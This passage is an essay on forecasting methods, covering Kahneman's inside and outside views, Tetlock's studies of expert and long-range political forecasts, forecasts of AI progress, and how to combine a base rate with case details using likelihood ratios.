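In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had done from the same point. Fox's own guess had been in that range, but after some thought he said that roughly 40% of such teams had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but nobody ever used the book.

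The team had taken what Kahneman calls the inside view, which starts from the case's own plan, its progress so far and the obstacles people can foresee. The outside view starts from the base rate in a reference class, then adjusts it for whatever is unusual about the case. Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, admits that the close match between Fox's figures and the result was a fluke, but defends the outside view on general grounds. Each possible mishap is too unlikely to plan for, but there are so many that something usually goes wrong, and the records of other projects already include the delays. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers neglect such records because they tend to see each problem as unique.

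The distinction between outside and inside views differs from the one between macrohistory and close study. Kahneman's team extrapolated from its own writing speed, and he counts that as an inside view. By the same standard, Roodman's growth curve is an inside view even though it covers 12,000 years, because it extends the record of the only world economy there has been. Turchin's 2010 forecast was also largely an inside view, because it came from a model of America's own wages, elites and debts. By contrast, a count of how often unpaid garrisons mutinied within a month would be an outside view built entirely from short episodes, and it would take close study to find out which garrisons had really gone unpaid.

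People have also stretched the term "outside view". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* lists several practices that go by the name, including using reference classes, extrapolating trends and combining many different approaches. These can give quite different answers. If 5% of comparable countries have a coup each year, but coups in one of them have been getting rarer for decades, calling both the base rate and the trend "the outside view" doesn't help a forecaster choose between them.

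### Scoring the experts

Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political forecasts for nearly twenty years and published the results as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. He recruited 284 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins, a typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed.

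Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the number of forecasts at about 28,000, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts it at more than 82,000. The larger figure probably counts each of the three probabilities separately.

Tetlock scored forecasters on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Someone who always gives the base rate can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one case from another.

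He compared the experts with random guessing and several simple rules. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces the book's scores on a combined measure of accuracy, where higher is better. "Foxes" and "hedgehogs" are two groups of experts with different styles of thinking.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own past | 0.035 |
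| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's own past | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Base rates for the whole period, including the years being forecast | 0.000 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, restrictive version | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, expansive version | −0.045 |

The experts did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. The statistical models did best, explaining 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while even the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

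Forecasts that copied recent base rates did worse than random guessing, as the bottom of the table shows. The rules that beat the experts extended each case's own record, which Kahneman would call an inside view. These results therefore don't seem to be the victory for the outside view that they are often taken to be. A base rate gives every case in the class the same probability, so it can't pick out the country that is about to differ from the others. Frequencies can also change, and Tetlock was collecting forecasts when the Cold War ended. Even base rates calculated with data from the years being forecast, which nobody could have had at the time, only equalled the experts.

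Most of Tetlock's questions were about events one to five years away, and most governments, budgets and growth rates change little over such periods. The success of extrapolation on these questions therefore doesn't show that centuries-long trends are useful to a forecaster.

The experts in the study comfortably beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, though many people remember it as proof that experts are no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock is partly responsible for this, because he and Gardner wrote that the average expert was "only a bit better" than the chimp, but he has since complained that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. The result also depends on how hard the questions are. Everyone would do well if asked whether France will invade Belgium next year, so a study made up of such questions couldn't show which experts forecast better.

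### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock looked for traits associated with accuracy. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, nor did being on the left or the right. Better-known experts did slightly worse. The clearest difference was in how people thought. Tetlock described it with a line of ancient Greek poetry that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had made famous: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing."

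Hedgehogs applied one main idea to many subjects and tended to pile up reasons on one side. They were more confident than foxes and readier to call things certain or impossible. Foxes used many ideas, changed direction more often in their explanations, and were better at changing their minds. Tetlock calculated how much each expert's confidence should have changed after a surprising result, given what they had said beforehand. Foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. If a surprise should have cut confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have dropped to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

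Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. Perhaps knowing more about a subject gave hedgehogs more material for defending their big idea, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Open-mindedness could also make forecasts worse. When Tetlock had the experts work through several imagined futures before forecasting, the hedgehogs dismissed the ones they disliked, and their scores didn't change. The foxes took them all seriously and became less accurate. This fits what Tetlock and Lebow found when experts divided the possible endings of the Cuban missile crisis into kinds.

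Foxes and hedgehogs differ in style of thought, and people can use either style at any scale of history. A biographer who explains every crisis of a reign by the king's vanity is a hedgehog, while a historian who explains two thousand years of Eurasian history by geography, disease, trade and luck may well be a fox. Tetlock did not compare people who study centuries with people who study single events, so his results don't show which group forecasts better.

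### Looking 25 years ahead

Old long-range forecasts are hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy found that many are too vague to score, and that even a precise forecast can become uncheckable if the relevant agency stops collecting the figures. However, Tetlock asked small groups of experts some precise questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last outcomes were known by 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

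The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Forecasters were asked which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the declaration with at least one test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 only, they were also asked where borders would change through secession or a dispute between states. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven proliferation specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. They spent about a minute on each country.

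The main measure was the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event that occurs scores 0.01, and if it doesn't occur they score 0.81. Lower is better. These are the average scores for the 25-year forecasts:

| | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| How often change occurred | 12% | 23% |
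| Score for always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Score for always giving the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat the base rate on both subjects, even though the researchers had calculated that rate afterwards from what happened, which gave it an unfair advantage. On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly more accurate. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the rest, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists gave the changes that happened a 37% chance and non-specialists gave them 41%.

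When specialists rated a country more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for other forecasters, so their lead on nuclear weapons did not come from predicting disaster everywhere. One specialist explained in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred most of them. The same specialist worried about India and Pakistan, which both tested weapons the next year, and thought North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb. North Korea tested its first in 2006.

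### Why expertise helped with bombs and not with borders

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested an explanation in a commentary on the study. Expertise should help most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country that wants a bomb needs certain materials and skills, and its leaders have to think the bomb is worth the sanctions, but borders change for many local reasons. In their reply, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues mostly accept this. They also ask how many specialists could claim to know the politics of secession in Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Iraq, Canada and Spain.

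The study tested knowledge of a topic, so it does not show how much close knowledge of a country would have helped. The border specialists had written about secession, civil war or boundary disputes in general, and may have known little about most of the places on the list. Someone who had spent years in Sudan, which split in 2011, might have done much better on that country.

The reply also suggests that the better proliferation forecasters were foxes. They gave lower probabilities than non-specialists did to most of the countries that a simple theory of insecure states would have predicted to become nuclear powers, such as Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. The suggestion is plausible, but Tetlock's team inferred it from the forecasts and hadn't measured the forecasters' styles of thinking.

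A bigger worry is that only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed status. The 12% in the table is five changes out of 42, because two of these countries were on both the 1988 and the 1997 lists and so were counted twice. The statistical test of the specialists' lead compared 126 average scores, one for each combination of country, year of questioning and time horizon. Six of these were for Pakistan, and a forecaster who is right about Pakistan over ten years will usually be right over 25. As with Conley and Kelly's neighbouring towns, the observations provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

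The same problem weakens one impressive figure in the reply. A government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the new nuclear powers, with false alarms in only 4% of other cases. Pakistan was the only country on either list that became a nuclear power within five years of the question. Eleven specialists made forecasts for Pakistan, so 82% seems to mean that nine of them gave it at least a 30% chance.

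History also happened only once, so the outcome can't tell us how large the risk was. In 1997 the specialists on average put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war in 2005, the others would have scored better.

Even so, the study is decent evidence that some people can make useful forecasts 25 years ahead. It is weaker evidence about how large the specialists' advantage is, or where else to expect one.

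### Whose base rate?

The 12% also depended on which countries Tetlock's team put on the list. In 1988 the team listed 21 countries that had a weapons programme, had once had one, or could plausibly build a bomb. Three of them, or 14%, acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years. If the list had included 200 countries, with Iceland and Fiji among them, the base rate would have been 1.5%. Both figures are correct, but the second would have badly misled a forecaster asking about Pakistan.

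Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe an old dispute over whether a unique event can have a probability at all. One answer is that every event is unique in some way, so whether it can have a probability depends on how one defines the reference class. That seems right, but someone then has to judge which differences matter before counting cases. The researchers who left out Iceland, for example, already knew something about it. Close knowledge of cases is therefore part of the outside view from the start, and a historian who knows which "republics" really held elections can improve a base rate without collecting new cases.

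### A recent test: forecasts of AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts of AI with eighteen months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly earned on short-range questions about world politics. Questions in the tournament that identified the first superforecasters were generally about events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

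Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

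Todd attributes his errors to uncertainty about which trend would hold. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would stay fast or fall back to the older rate. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

Following the newest trend worked better here, but that doesn't prove splitting the difference was a mistake. If half of all such speed-ups last, a forecast halfway between the trends is sensible and will still miss every time. To know how much weight to give a recent acceleration, a forecaster would need to know how often comparable accelerations lasted, and Todd's case is only one example. The misses are also less independent than they look, since anyone who underestimated how fast the models would improve was likely to be wrong about test scores, mathematics and revenue together. Todd was comparing an older trend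 with a newer one in the same field, so the result is weak evidence about whether to rely on trends or base rates.

People who expected still more acceleration overshot. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far, so projecting the test scores straight onto the economy would have been a mistake.

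### Putting a base rate and a detail together

A forecaster who takes the outside view starts with a base rate and then adjusts it, using a standard calculation. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of breaking down in the next decade, based on its reference class. The forecaster then learns that its soldiers are loyal to their commanders rather than to the government, as Sulla's were when they followed him to Rome without most of his senior officers. Suppose also that such loyalty is four times as common in states about to break down as in other states.

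Out of 1,000 states in this class, 100 would break down and 900 wouldn't. If soldiers were loyal to their commanders in 60% of the first group and 15% of the second, that would be 60 states that break down and 135 that don't. So about 31% of the 195 states with this feature would break down.

The shortcut is to use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

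The detail is 4 times as common before breakdown as it is otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 4. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is 4 chances in 13, or 31%.

If the base rate were 3%, the odds would rise from 3:97 to 12:97, and the chance would be only about 11%. The same alarming fact about the army leads to very different forecasts depending on the base rate. Someone who had read only about the army could not choose between them, while someone who had only counted states would still forecast 3% or 10%.

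The likelihood ratio is usually the least reliable number. To estimate it, a historian needs to know how often soldiers were loyal to their commanders in states that survived, and histories of famous collapses leave those states out. The 10% would rise to 18% if the true ratio were 2, and to 47% if it were 8.

The base rate also has to cover the same period as the forecast. If the risk stays constant and each decade is independent, a 10% chance per decade becomes about 23% over 25 years (1 − 0.9^2.5 = 0.23). Tetlock and colleagues found that people whose five-year forecasts were 10% or higher usually raised the probability too little when forecasting longer periods.

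### Counting the same fact twice

The calculation is wrong if the detail was already used to define the class. Suppose the 10% came from a list of states whose armies were loyal to their commanders. Every state on the list has this feature, so learning that the new case has it too leaves the estimate at 10%, and multiplying by four would count the army's loyalty twice.

Partial overlap is more common and harder to notice. A forecaster might use a class of states that had recently had a civil war, many of which would have armies of this kind. If, within that class, the feature appeared in 80% of the states that broke down and 70% of those that didn't, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.14, and a 10% probability would rise to 11%. The ratio of 4 came from comparing states in general and doesn't apply to a class where the feature is common.

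Details can also overlap with each other. Suppose the forecaster learns that generals pay their troops with their own money, and that this too is four times as common before a breakdown. Soldiers are probably loyal to their commanders because the commanders pay them. If the two facts nearly always occur together, the second adds almost no information, and the chance stays close to 31%. Multiplying both ratios would wrongly raise it from 10% to 64%. People who know a case well are especially prone to this error, because they can list a dozen worrying facts that all have the same cause.

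### Dividing the reading time

Few forecasters have time to properly study both a particular case and the class of similar cases. Kahneman's team spent a year on the details of its project but learned more about when it would finish by asking Seymour Fox one question. The question took little time to ask and the answer could have been almost anything, so it was worth asking early. A rough base rate usually takes about an hour to find, so it is a sensible place to begin.

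After that, it makes sense to pursue whichever evidence could most change the estimate. In the invented example, suppose the forecaster is fairly confident of the 10% but hasn't yet looked into the army. If the soldiers are loyal to their commanders, the chance rises to 31%, and if not, it falls to about 5%. Another week on the reference class might move the 10% only to 9% or 11%, so the forecaster should read about the army.

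If everyone already knows about the army, but two reasonable reference classes give base rates of 3% and 10%, the forecast could be 11% or 31% depending on which class is right. Another book about the generals would probably repeat what the forecaster knows. Finding out which past states this one resembles would be more useful, and that may mean reading closely about several of them.

A change in an estimate, however large, matters only if someone would act on it. An embassy that would send its staff home at a 25% risk has good reason to find out about the army, because the answer could raise the estimate from 10% to 31%. It has much less reason to find out whether the risk is 3% or 10%, because the staff would stay either way. Before doing the research, a forecaster can write down the estimate that each likely finding would lead to. If all the estimates lead to the same decision, the time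 is better spent on something else.
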